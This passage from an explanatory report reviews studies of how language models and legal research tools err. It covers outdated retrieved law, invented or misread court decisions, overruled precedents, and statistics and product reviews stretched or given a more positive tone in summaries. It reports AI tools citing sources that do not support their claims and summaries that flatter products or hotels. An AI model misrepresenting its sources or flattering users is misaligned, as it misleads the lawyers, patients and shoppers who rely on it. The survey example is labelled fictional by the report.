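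Llama-3.1-8B changed 30 percent of its correct medical answers, and Qwen2.5-7B changed 37 percent, when shown the old document under a neutral heading that gave only its year. The figures rose to 66 and 75 percent when the prompt also instructed the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge.

On legal questions, with the instruction to follow the document, the losses were:

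| Model | Correct legal answers | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55 | 34 (62%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54 | 33 (61%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 26 (35%) |

These conditions were harsh because the prompt labeled the old document "most current" and instructed the model to follow it, so the results with the neutral heading are a better guide to ordinary use. Greater knowledge did not prevent the problem. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 percent of the questions correctly without documents, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

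Models can't simply distrust what they retrieve, because in the medical tests an up-to-date document corrected 97 to 100 percent of the answers they had got wrong without it. They need to know whether a document still applies, and they often fail to work this out from its date alone. In another test with 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date of the question, so that the same old document was valid at first and outdated later. Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. With a sentence stating when the old guidance stopped applying, they switched in 50 and 47 cases. Smaller models improved much less. A legal database would therefore do better to give models the date a version expired as well as the date it began.

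Some older models made the opposite mistake of relying on their training data when the prompt contained newer text. *BLT* (2023), a test of basic legal tasks, put amended provisions of the US Code into the prompt and asked models to return them. Claude 2.1 gave the original wording instead in 17 of 1,000 attempts.

### Choosing between versions the model knows

A date filter also has to use the right date, and real cases often contain several. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out from the facts which version of a law applies. Its benchmark, TALD-Bench, contains 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code had replaced several statutes on 1 January 2021, so courts in those years applied the old law to some disputes and the Code to others. Half of the judgments apply the old law and half apply the Code.

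The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and had to list the provisions that apply. The score for each case is

(provisions that the model and the court both cite, in the same version) / (provisions that the model, the court or both cite)

If the court applied three provisions of the old Contract Law, a model that cites two of them correctly and gives the Civil Code version of the third scores 2/3. A model that gives the Civil Code version of all three scores 0. Citing an irrelevant extra provision also lowers the score, so even a model that always chose the right version would rarely score 1.

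Huang and colleagues tested nine models on samples of 100 old-law and 100 new-law cases, and repeated this four times. The last column of the table shows the effect of a short hint to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
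| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Every model scored at least 0.70 when the new law governed and below 0.25 when the old law did. Depending on the model, 69 to 94 percent of errors consisted of applying the Civil Code where the court had applied an earlier statute. These shares are weighted, so in a case that requires three laws, each missed law counts as a third of an error. The reverse error made up at most 14 percent.

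The models could usually tell the old law from the new and state the rules for which one applies, but they didn't use this knowledge when they read a case, so ignorance of the old law doesn't explain their errors well. Huang and colleagues showed the models 50 provisions and asked whether each came from the Civil Code or the earlier statute. The models got 88 to 100 percent right, where guessing would give 50 percent. On 16 questions about which law applies under a stated condition, all of them scored above 80 percent.

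But recognizing a version is easier than recalling it. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on scored highest, at 61 percent. On average, 85 percent of the errors named the right statute with the wrong version label. For GPT-5.4, reasoning changed the kind of error more than the number. Among its labelling errors, the share with a missing label fell from 60 to 30 percent, while the share with an invented label rose from 8 to 19 percent. The models' knowledge of versions is therefore less complete than the 50 questions about provisions suggest.

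The hint contained no legal rule and no information about the case, yet it raised the old-law scores of all nine models in the table. It did not help in every configuration, since Qwen3-30B without its reasoning mode scored 0.29 without the hint and 0.26 with it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models tend to settle on the newer law without checking whether it applies. The results fit that explanation, but the researchers tested the hint only on old-law cases, where a hint that merely pushed models towards older law would also have raised the scores.

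Their results for newer models suggest how large such a shift might be. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.12 on old-law cases and 0.79 on new-law cases without reasoning, and 0.41 and 0.68 at medium reasoning effort. It gained much more on old law than it lost on new law, so it got better at telling the cases apart, but some of the gain probably came from choosing the old law more often. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.32 and 0.72 at maximum effort. Every GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 model that Huang and colleagues tested did worse on old-law cases than on new-law cases at every setting.

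A date filter alone would not solve this problem, because Chinese law has exceptions to non-retroactivity. The Civil Code can govern earlier events if it protects the parties' rights better or fills a gap in the old law. If two companies signed a contract in 2019 and disagree about a 2022 delivery, the old law governs how they formed the contract and the Code governs the delivery. A system that extracts only the date of signing would retrieve the wrong law for the delivery.

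## How court decisions are invented, misread or cited after being overruled

In common-law countries such as the United States, earlier decisions can bind later courts, so a lawyer has to know that a decision exists, what it decided and whether a later court has overruled it. Language models make mistakes on all three. An invented decision is the easiest to catch, because a search for it finds nothing. A misread decision turns up in the search, so the reader has to open it to notice the error. Even opening an overruled decision may not help, because overruling doesn't change its text, which can contain exactly the words that the answer quotes.

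### Invented decisions

ChatGPT invented several decisions for the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from a federal appeals court in 2018. A real *Varghese* case from 2008, against a different Chinese company, is unrelated.

For a short time, anyone who looked up one fake decision in Westlaw or Lexis, the two main American legal databases, would have found it. A judge had attached a copy to his order in June 2023, and according to UNC Law Library, both databases loaded its full text and added live links to the decisions it cited, which led to other fake cases. Within a few days they replaced the text with an image. Both databases have also occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation.

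*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, who compared eight generations of ChatGPT models and found that newer ones did not consistently produce fewer hallucinated citations. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Still, anyone who looks up a wholly invented decision will usually discover within a minute or two that it doesn't exist.

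### Real decisions that say something else

Lawyers cite a decision for its holding, the point of law that the court decided. A lookup shows that the decision exists but not what it held. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study with American public defenders, one lawyer described asking Westlaw's or Lexis's AI, as an example, whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The AI might answer that the courts are split and cite a case for the conditions of the defense, but the case "does not say what the AI assistant said it says." By October 2026, Charlotin's database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. According to Demir, 933 of them involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for.

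In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) measured how often commercial research tools make such errors. They tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three retrieve documents from the companies' own databases. For comparison, they tested GPT-4 without search.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions to suit the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Another 70 depended on a particular place or time, for example because a court had overruled a case. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Another grader independently scored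 48 of the answers and agreed with the first grade 85 percent of the time.

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is either incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source that doesn't support it. Suppose an answer correctly says that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer is "grounded" if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it is misgrounded and counts as hallucinated even though the statement is true. If it cites nothing, it is "ungrounded" and counts as incomplete, as do refusals.

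| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an overview in an online legal research journal. Retrieval therefore helped, but the last row of the table makes Ask Practical Law AI look better than it is. It searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, not the case law itself, and it often gave no usable answer. Excluding incomplete answers, nearly half of its answers were hallucinated. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers contain more statements that could be wrong, which may partly explain its higher hallucination rate.

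Many of the errors come from the way judges write. An opinion typically recounts what the parties argued and what a lower court decided before it gives its own ruling, so it can contain a clear statement of a rule that the court goes on to reject. The following examples are all from Magesh and colleagues:

- In *Doo v. Packwood*, a trial court had found that a ban on running a grocery store in a building was unenforceable. The appeals court reversed that finding, but Westlaw's tool presented it as the outcome of the case.
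- In *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock*, a defendant argued that a section of federal law was unconstitutional. The court rejected the argument, but Westlaw's tool reported that the court had accepted it.
- In *Byrd v. State*, Missouri's highest court struck down a law against sleeping on state-owned land. Lexis+ AI described the law as though it were in force and cited *Byrd* as the source.

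A reader who searched these opinions for a key phrase would probably find it and could take this as confirmation. To catch the mistake, they would have to read far enough to see who was speaking and what the court did next. Magesh and colleagues therefore consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

The tools failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents, but errors in reasoning about them contributed to 61 percent of its hallucinated answers. Agreeing with a mistaken user contributed to at most 6 percent of any tool's hallucinated answers, and accuracy was highest on questions with a false premise.

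### The vendors' objections and later tests

The first version of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. In a statement that appears in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company objected that this product was not meant for researching primary law and that Westlaw's tool was the right one. The company had refused three requests from Magesh and colleagues for access to Westlaw's tool. It gave them access after the first results came out, and they found that Westlaw's tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three legal research tools.

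Thomson Reuters replied to the updated study that its own tests showed about 90 percent accuracy on the questions customers actually ask, and that the study included types of question it rarely or never sees. This is a reasonable objection to using 33 percent as an estimate of the error rate in everyday research, which Magesh and colleagues don't claim to have measured. They chose difficult questions on purpose to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the vendors' marketing suggested, and difficult questions are fair for that purpose. The company's figure is hard to assess because it has not published its questions and grades.

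In *Stanford study finds Lexis AI provides accurate responses*, a reply to the first version of the study by Magesh and colleagues, LexisNexis promises "not perfection" but that all linked citations are "hallucination-free". This is a much weaker promise than it sounds, because in practice it means only that the links lead to real documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it gave a working link to a real case by a different judge.

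LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study did not cover the companies' newer products, Lexis's Protégé and Westlaw's current CoCounsel, both released in 2025. It also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found false quotations from real authorities in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. One brief is not enough to tell how often this happens, but it shows that this error still occurs with a newer product.

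In July 2025, the testing firm Vals AI compared ChatGPT with three specialized legal tools, Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack. According to LLRX's overview, the legal tools answered 78 to 81 percent of the questions correctly, ChatGPT with web search 80 percent and human lawyers 69 percent. The comparison did not include Lexis or Westlaw. In a randomized trial with 127 law students, those who used a tool with retrieval made about as many hallucination errors as those without AI, while those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval made more. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of this research, notes that such studies appear slowly and measure different tasks. The rates of 17 to 33 percent therefore remain the best-known figures for Lexis and Westlaw, but they apply to the tools as they were in spring 2024.

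### When the right holding is missing

If a search fails to find the right decision, a model should report that instead of using the nearest one. Demir used the CaseHOLD dataset to test whether models do this. American judges often put a short summary of a case's holding in parentheses after the citation. Each CaseHOLD question contains a passage with this summary removed and five possible holdings, the right one and four similarly worded holdings from other cases.

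Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five is right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir then replaced the right holding with a similarly worded one from another case, so "none" became the correct answer. The test included six ordinary language models and four "decision models", a type that appeared in September 2026 and gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows how often each model chose a holding when none was right, and how often it chose "none" when the right holding was there.

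| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 38% | 4% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Language model | 62% | 7% |
| Mistral Small | Language model | 65% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language model | 86% | 2% |
| Jev | Decision model | 30% | 26% |
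| d1-ultra | Decision model | 41% | 10% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 57% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision model | 61% | 10% |

The first column of percentages counts any wrong holding, whether it was the substitute or one of the four that CaseHOLD already offered. In one question, a court declined to introduce a remedy that looked better for the appellant in hindsight. The substitute, a holding from another case about remedies that a party had not pursued in time, suits the passage well enough, and all six language models chose it.

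These are mostly small, cheap models, and Demir ran them at their lowest reasoning settings, so the strongest models might do better. On the other hand, the test made abstaining easy by listing "none" among the options. A user who asks a chatbot for a case that supports an argument usually doesn't give it that option.

Jev's caution also led it to reject about one in four questions that did have a right answer. Combining two models worked better. When Demir accepted an answer from Gemini only if pplx-decider gave the same one, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of the questions, but the share that a person would have to review unnecessarily rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. Many lawyers would probably accept that trade, since a wrong citation can end up in a court filing and a needless review takes a few minutes.

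### Decisions that a later court has overruled

The text of an overruled decision does not show that it was overruled, because the overruling appears in a later decision. American lawyers therefore use citators, services such as Shepard's on Lexis and KeyCite on Westlaw that record how later courts have treated a decision. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2025) explains that a later court can overrule a decision, criticize its reasoning or "distinguish" it by finding that it does not apply to the new facts. Citators can miss or misjudge such treatment.

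Some errors involving overruled cases have the same cause as the error in the tenancy answer. LLRX's overview mentions an administrative law exam in which OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, a month after the model's training cutoff.

A model can also be given the newer decision and still get the law wrong. In one of Magesh and colleagues' examples, Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, which had allowed police to search a car without a warrant when the driver couldn't produce identification. It cited *People v. Lopez* as support, but *Lopez* had overturned *Arturo D.* on this point. A lawyer who ran only *Lopez* through a citator would not be checking whether *Arturo D.* was still good law.

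Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from a case that KeyCite had marked as no longer good law, without giving any citation. Magesh and colleagues never saw it cite a marked case. They suspect that the tool writes the text first and adds citations afterwards, leaving out the marked cases. If so, readers don't see the citation that would let them spot the error.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can recognize an overruling when they have the text. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court decisions in which a majority had explicitly said that it was overruling the earlier one. The models received the full text of the later decision, with a median length of about 17,600 words, and performed three tasks:

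1. Name the decision or decisions that this one overruled.
2. Say whether it overruled a particular earlier decision, by answering "true", "false" or "unknown". The right answer was always "true".
3. Say whether the earlier decision overruled the later one, which is impossible. The right answer was always "false".

| Model | Named the overruled decision | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the impossible claim |
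|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |

The weaker models almost never named the overruled decision correctly, while the two strongest did so about seven times in ten. A model got no credit for a partly right answer, such as naming only one of the two decisions that *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled. Some answers were impossible. When asked what a 1914 decision had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a 1925 case that the text doesn't mention. Yet the same model rejected 92 percent of the impossible claims when asked about them directly.

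Zhang and colleagues conclude from this contrast that the models use simple logic instead of understanding the opinions. A high score on the impossible claims is indeed no evidence of legal understanding, because comparing two dates is enough to reject them, and a model that answered "false" to everything would also get a perfect score. But failing to confirm a real overruling doesn't always mean that a model failed to understand it. Part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score reflects caution, since it named the overruled decisions correctly in 173 cases but confirmed only 100 overrulings, mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times.

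GPT-5 was less cautious. It answered "unknown" only 3 times and denied 55 real overrulings. A wrong denial is worse for a lawyer than "unknown", because it suggests that the old decision still stands, while "unknown" prompts a further check. GPT-5 also did much better on recent decisions. It named the overruled case in 82 percent of the pairs since 1954 but in only 35 percent of those from before 1882, though only 17 pairs were that old. The test used models from 2025, and newer ones may well read long opinions better. The test was also easier than ordinary research in one respect, because the model was given the overruling decision and did not have to find it.

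### Legal warrant and the *Casey* standard

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose a way of grading that would separate these errors. They look at each claim that could change what a user does, such as a filing deadline or a statement about who has a right. The claim has "legal warrant" if the authority behind it passes five tests:

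- **Existence:** the source is real, including any quotation from it.
- **Support:** it backs this particular claim.
- **Applicability:** it governs in this place, in this court and on these facts.
- **Currency:** it is good law on the relevant date.
- **Status:** it has the force that the answer gives it. A dissenting judge's opinion, for example, is not binding law.

Their example of an overruled decision is *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. Under *Casey*, an abortion restriction was unconstitutional if it placed an "undue burden" on women seeking an abortion before the fetus was viable. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. The test question is whether the undue-burden standard still applies to constitutional challenges to abortion restrictions in 2026, and the wrong answer is yes, with a citation to *Casey*.

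The answer passes the first test because *Casey* exists. The decision only partly supports the answer, since it set this standard but doesn't establish that the standard still applies. It also concerned the right country and the right kind of challenge. The answer fails on currency because *Dobbs* overruled *Casey*, and on status because it presents *Casey* as controlling law. A reader who opened *Casey* to check the description of the standard would find it accurate.

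Magesh and colleagues had seen a real tool make a similar mistake. In a trial run that they did not include in their error rates, Lexis+ AI applied the undue-burden standard and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that describes *Casey* and that no court had overturned. The list of sources correctly showed a positive Shepard's symbol beside *Reynolds*, but the answer depended on *Casey*, which had been overruled.

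Taranukhin and Shwartz grade the response as a whole separately from how well its claims are supported. Depending on the question, a system should answer, narrow its answer, ask for missing facts, warn the user, correct a false premise or abstain. They wrote three answers to the *Casey* question and graded them as follows.

| Answer | Source exists | On topic | Sentence supported | Claim warranted | Suitable response |
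|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, under *Casey* | Pass | Pass | Partial | Fail | Fail |
| Constitutional law is controversial, so no summary is possible | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| No, *Dobbs* overruled *Casey*, though state law may differ | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The refusal makes no false claim about the law, but it fails as a response because a clear answer is available.

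They also want serious errors to count for more, so each claim gets a weight for the harm it could do. The error score is the total weight of the unwarranted claims divided by the total weight of all claims. If an answer contains a wrong deadline with a weight of 3 and two correct background statements with a weight of 1 each, its score is 3/5, or 0.6, although only one claim in three is wrong.

The evidence for the proposal is thin so far. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote all 18 answers in their pilot themselves and deliberately gave the faulty ones real, relevant sources. Checks for existence and topic were therefore certain to miss the faults, and the pilot doesn't measure how often real systems make such errors. The tests would also take a lot of expert time, which Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate at 125 to 250 hours for a first benchmark of 250 questions. Lawyers will still disagree about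 unsettled law, and the proposal is to label such disagreement instead of forcing a single answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that their proposal would be less urgent if the new tests rarely changed the ranking of real systems or the faults found in them. The results from Lexis and Westlaw suggest that the tests would reveal faults that a check for existence misses, but nobody has yet applied the full set to a deployed tool.

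## How statistics and findings are stretched beyond their sources

Statistics can mislead in the same way as *Casey*, since the number does appear in the source. To use a statistic correctly, a writer has to know whom the researchers counted, when they counted them, and what the number is a share of. These details are also the easiest to drop when a text has to be short.

### One survey, seven false claims

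The numbers in this example are fictional. In 2023, a tenants' advice centre in Leipzig surveyed 120 clients who had received a notice of termination the year before. Of the 48 who had objected, 36 (75 percent) still lived in their flats, compared with 36 of the 72 (50 percent) who had not objected. In a similar survey in 2021, 70 percent of those who had objected still lived in their flats.

| Claim in a text written in 2026 | What is wrong with it |
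|---|---|
| "In 2023, 75 percent of German tenants who objected kept their flats." | Wider population. The survey covered clients of one advice centre, who had help that many tenants lack. |
| "75 percent of the centre's clients who object now keep their flats." | Old figure as current. The law on objections changed in 2025. |
| "75 percent of the clients with a notice kept their flats." | Swapped denominator. The right figure is 72 of 120, or 60 percent. |
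| "Clients who objected were 25 percent more likely to stay." | Swapped unit. The gap is 25 percentage points, and going from 50 to 75 is an increase of 50 percent. |
| "Objecting raised the clients' chances of staying." | Correlation as cause. Clients with strong cases may have been more likely to object. |
| "By 2033, every objection will succeed." | Projected trend. This draws a straight line through two surveys. |
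| "75.3 percent of those who objected stayed." | Added precision. No whole number of people out of 48 gives 75.3 percent. |

Errors like these can combine. "Objecting gives German tenants a 75.3 percent chance of keeping their homes" contains four of them.

It is hard to say how often language models stretch statistics and findings in ordinary use, because the evidence covers narrower questions. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how broadly models word scientific findings. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models change the tone of a text when they summarize it. Neither study counts how often models swap denominators, project trends or add decimals.

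*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) comes somewhat closer for one field. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers, producing 1,800 summaries. Unsupported claims were the main failure of all three models, but that category is much broader than stretched figures. Giving the models material from a database of medical research produced a "statistically significant" improvement, but the average faithfulness score rose by only 0.013. Statistical significance means that chance is an unlikely explanation, not that the effect is large, and a summary that reported a "significant improvement" could easily blur the two.

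### Broader conclusions in summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts, drawn from a set of 200. Half of the abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were summaries of 100 full medical articles. Two experts checked the originals and the summaries for three kinds of broad conclusion:

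- Generics, which describe a whole category without any quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- Conclusions in the present tense, which turn what happened in one sample into something that happens in general.
- Recommendations, such as a statement that doctors should consider a treatment.

A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from a model, coded 100 of them and largely agreed.

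One of the originals was a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. Over 26 weeks, the drug improved their blood sugar control more than a placebo did at two specific weekly doses. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. In another case, women with a history of gestational diabetes had a lower risk of type 2 diabetes for each additional favourable factor. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The coders listed this as a change of tense, but it also presents a correlation as a cause.

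Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts: a plain request for a summary, an instruction to work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. For the models that received all three, the table shows the share of their summaries of the 100 medical abstracts that contained at least one broad conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20 percent did.

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
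|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when they try not to, but they haven't tested that explanation. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7.

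Most of the newer models also did worse than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human approval encourages confident, widely applicable wording, but they can't confirm this with their data.

The human-written summaries covered the same 100 medical articles and came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts summarize research for other experts. The models' summaries were significantly broader than the articles, while the human ones were not. The paper's abstract describes the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" than the human ones to contain broad generalizations.

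This description treats an odds ratio, 4.85, as a ratio of shares. Odds divide the share of summaries that have a broad conclusion by the share that don't, so when broad conclusions are common, an odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of the shares. In the extreme case of LLaMA 3.3, the paper reports a tendency to generalize 39 times that of the abstracts, but the shares in the table above are 89 and 20 percent, a ratio of about four and a half. The difference is still large, and the finding that these models generalize more than the experts holds up. However, "people" here means specialists writing for specialists, and Peters and Chin-Yee note that university press offices have stronger reasons to exaggerate.

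A conclusion broader than its source isn't necessarily false. One original text reported that drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them, which Peters and Chin-Yee counted as an overgeneralization. Other research may well justify the present tense, but they checked claims only against the original text, so their rates measure how often claims went beyond the source rather than how often they were false.

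Nobody seems to have repeated the test on the leading models of 2026. The nearest follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), asked people and models to rate scientific statements rather than summarize them. Models rated both generics and other scientific conclusions higher than laypeople and experts did. In free responses, ChatGPT-5 favored generics for reporting science, while people clearly disliked them. This suggests that one reason for the broad summaries is that models overrate how credible generics are. But DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings with related findings or scientific consensus, so some of the high ratings may have been appropriate.

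Sometimes the source itself overstates its findings. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly articles state their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion. A model that can read only the abstract, perhaps because the full article is behind a paywall, could therefore overstate the result even if it summarized the abstract faithfully. Thelwall did not test whether this makes models' answers overconfident, and the strength ratings themselves came from a language model.

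### Summaries of product reviews

Alessa and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego, tested whether AI summaries kept the tone of their sources. They had models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews, then used GPT-4o-mini to label each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. They counted a change of framing whenever the two labels differed, which happened in 26.42 percent of cases on average.

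*How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, UC San Diego's account of the study by Alessa and colleagues, rounds the average to 26.5 percent and applies it to reviews, but that average also includes interviews. The study's separate rates for six models average about 22 percent for reviews and about 30 percent for interviews.

Some of these apparent changes may be labelling errors. When the researchers tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92 percent of the time. If it mislabelled 8 percent of the originals and, independently, 8 percent of the summaries, up to 15 percent of the pairs would seem to change even if every summary were faithful. The actual share is probably lower, because the labeller is likely to make similar mistakes on a review and its summary. Still, three of the models had rates of only 14.5 to 16 percent on reviews.

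A change of label between a source and its summary can also be harmless. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a tablet review that opens with praise and ends with the customer returning the tablet. The review was labeled neutral and the summary, which mentions the return, was labeled negative, but few shoppers would feel misled by the difference.

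To test whether a change of framing affects decisions, the researchers recruited 70 people. Some read original reviews of products such as headsets and radios, and others read summaries. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for those who read the originals. They were also willing to pay 4.5 percent more. The paper describes people as being "32% more likely" to buy after reading a summary, but 32 is the difference in percentage points. The relative increase is about 60 percent, so the paper's wording understates the effect.

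The choice of summaries matters more. Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers that they had used only summaries that wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The experiment therefore shows that a misleadingly positive summary can make people want a product, at least when they don't have to pay for it, but not that AI summaries in general do so. In the earlier version of the paper, each of the four models made this kind of change in only about 4 percent of its review summaries. The most common change was from positive to neutral.

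As a rough calculation, if 4 percent of summaries raised the intention to buy by 32 points and the rest had no effect, the average would rise by a little over one point. The shifts from positive to neutral could cancel out that rise. A peer reviewer also objected that the study has no comparison with human summarizers, so it doesn't show whether people would distort the reviews less.

Asking Llama-3-8B to be unbiased and not to alter the sentiment made little difference to how often it changed the framing. The rate fell from 21.9 to 21.0 percent for interviews and rose from 14.5 to 15.2 percent for reviews.

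AI summaries on real websites may be more positive than the text they summarise. *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, compares AI summaries of hotel reviews with the reviews themselves. The summaries were more positive by an average of 0.23 on the study's sentiment scale, and by up to 0.45 for low-quality hotels. The gap was also larger for hotels with few reviews. The study is observational, so it can't establish the cause, but the pattern is worrying because a flattering summary can hurt travellers most when the hotel is bad.

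### What the 60 percent figure refers to

The product-review study is also known for a 60 percent hallucination rate, but that figure comes from a separate test that did not involve products. Models had to judge whether descriptions of political news were true. The researchers collected 2,801 real descriptions from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC, all published after the models' training cutoffs, and paired each with a version that stated the opposite.

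The final paper's figure of 60.33 percent appears to be the average share of true, recent political news that three small models did not recognize as true. In the earlier version of the paper, Llama-3-8B confirmed 75 percent of the true items, Llama-3.2-3B 35 percent and Phi-3-mini 9 percent, which means they failed to confirm 60.33 percent on average.

Missing training data explains only part of this. The same models failed to confirm about 55 percent of true news items from before their training cutoffs. Phi-3-mini rejected 98 percent of the false recent items and 91 percent of the true ones, so it was answering "false" to nearly everything. These results can't be used to estimate how often a current chatbot with web search hallucinates.

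UC San Diego's account explains that the questions concerned news items. But Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, an article with a journalist's byline, states that AI hallucinated 60 percent of the time "when queried about the products", and later that this happened when users asked about the reviews. The article attaches the percentage to the wrong set of questions, the same kind of error as in the tenants' survey.

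## When the cited page does not back the sentence

A reader can catch the misplaced 60 percent figure by opening the university's own account of the study. The links in AI search answers are a less reliable check, because the linked page often doesn't contain the claim it is cited for, even when the page is reputable and the claim is true.

### How an answer gets its links

When a model writes its answer from retrieved pages, either it marks which page goes with which sentence as it writes, or a later step adds links to the finished text.

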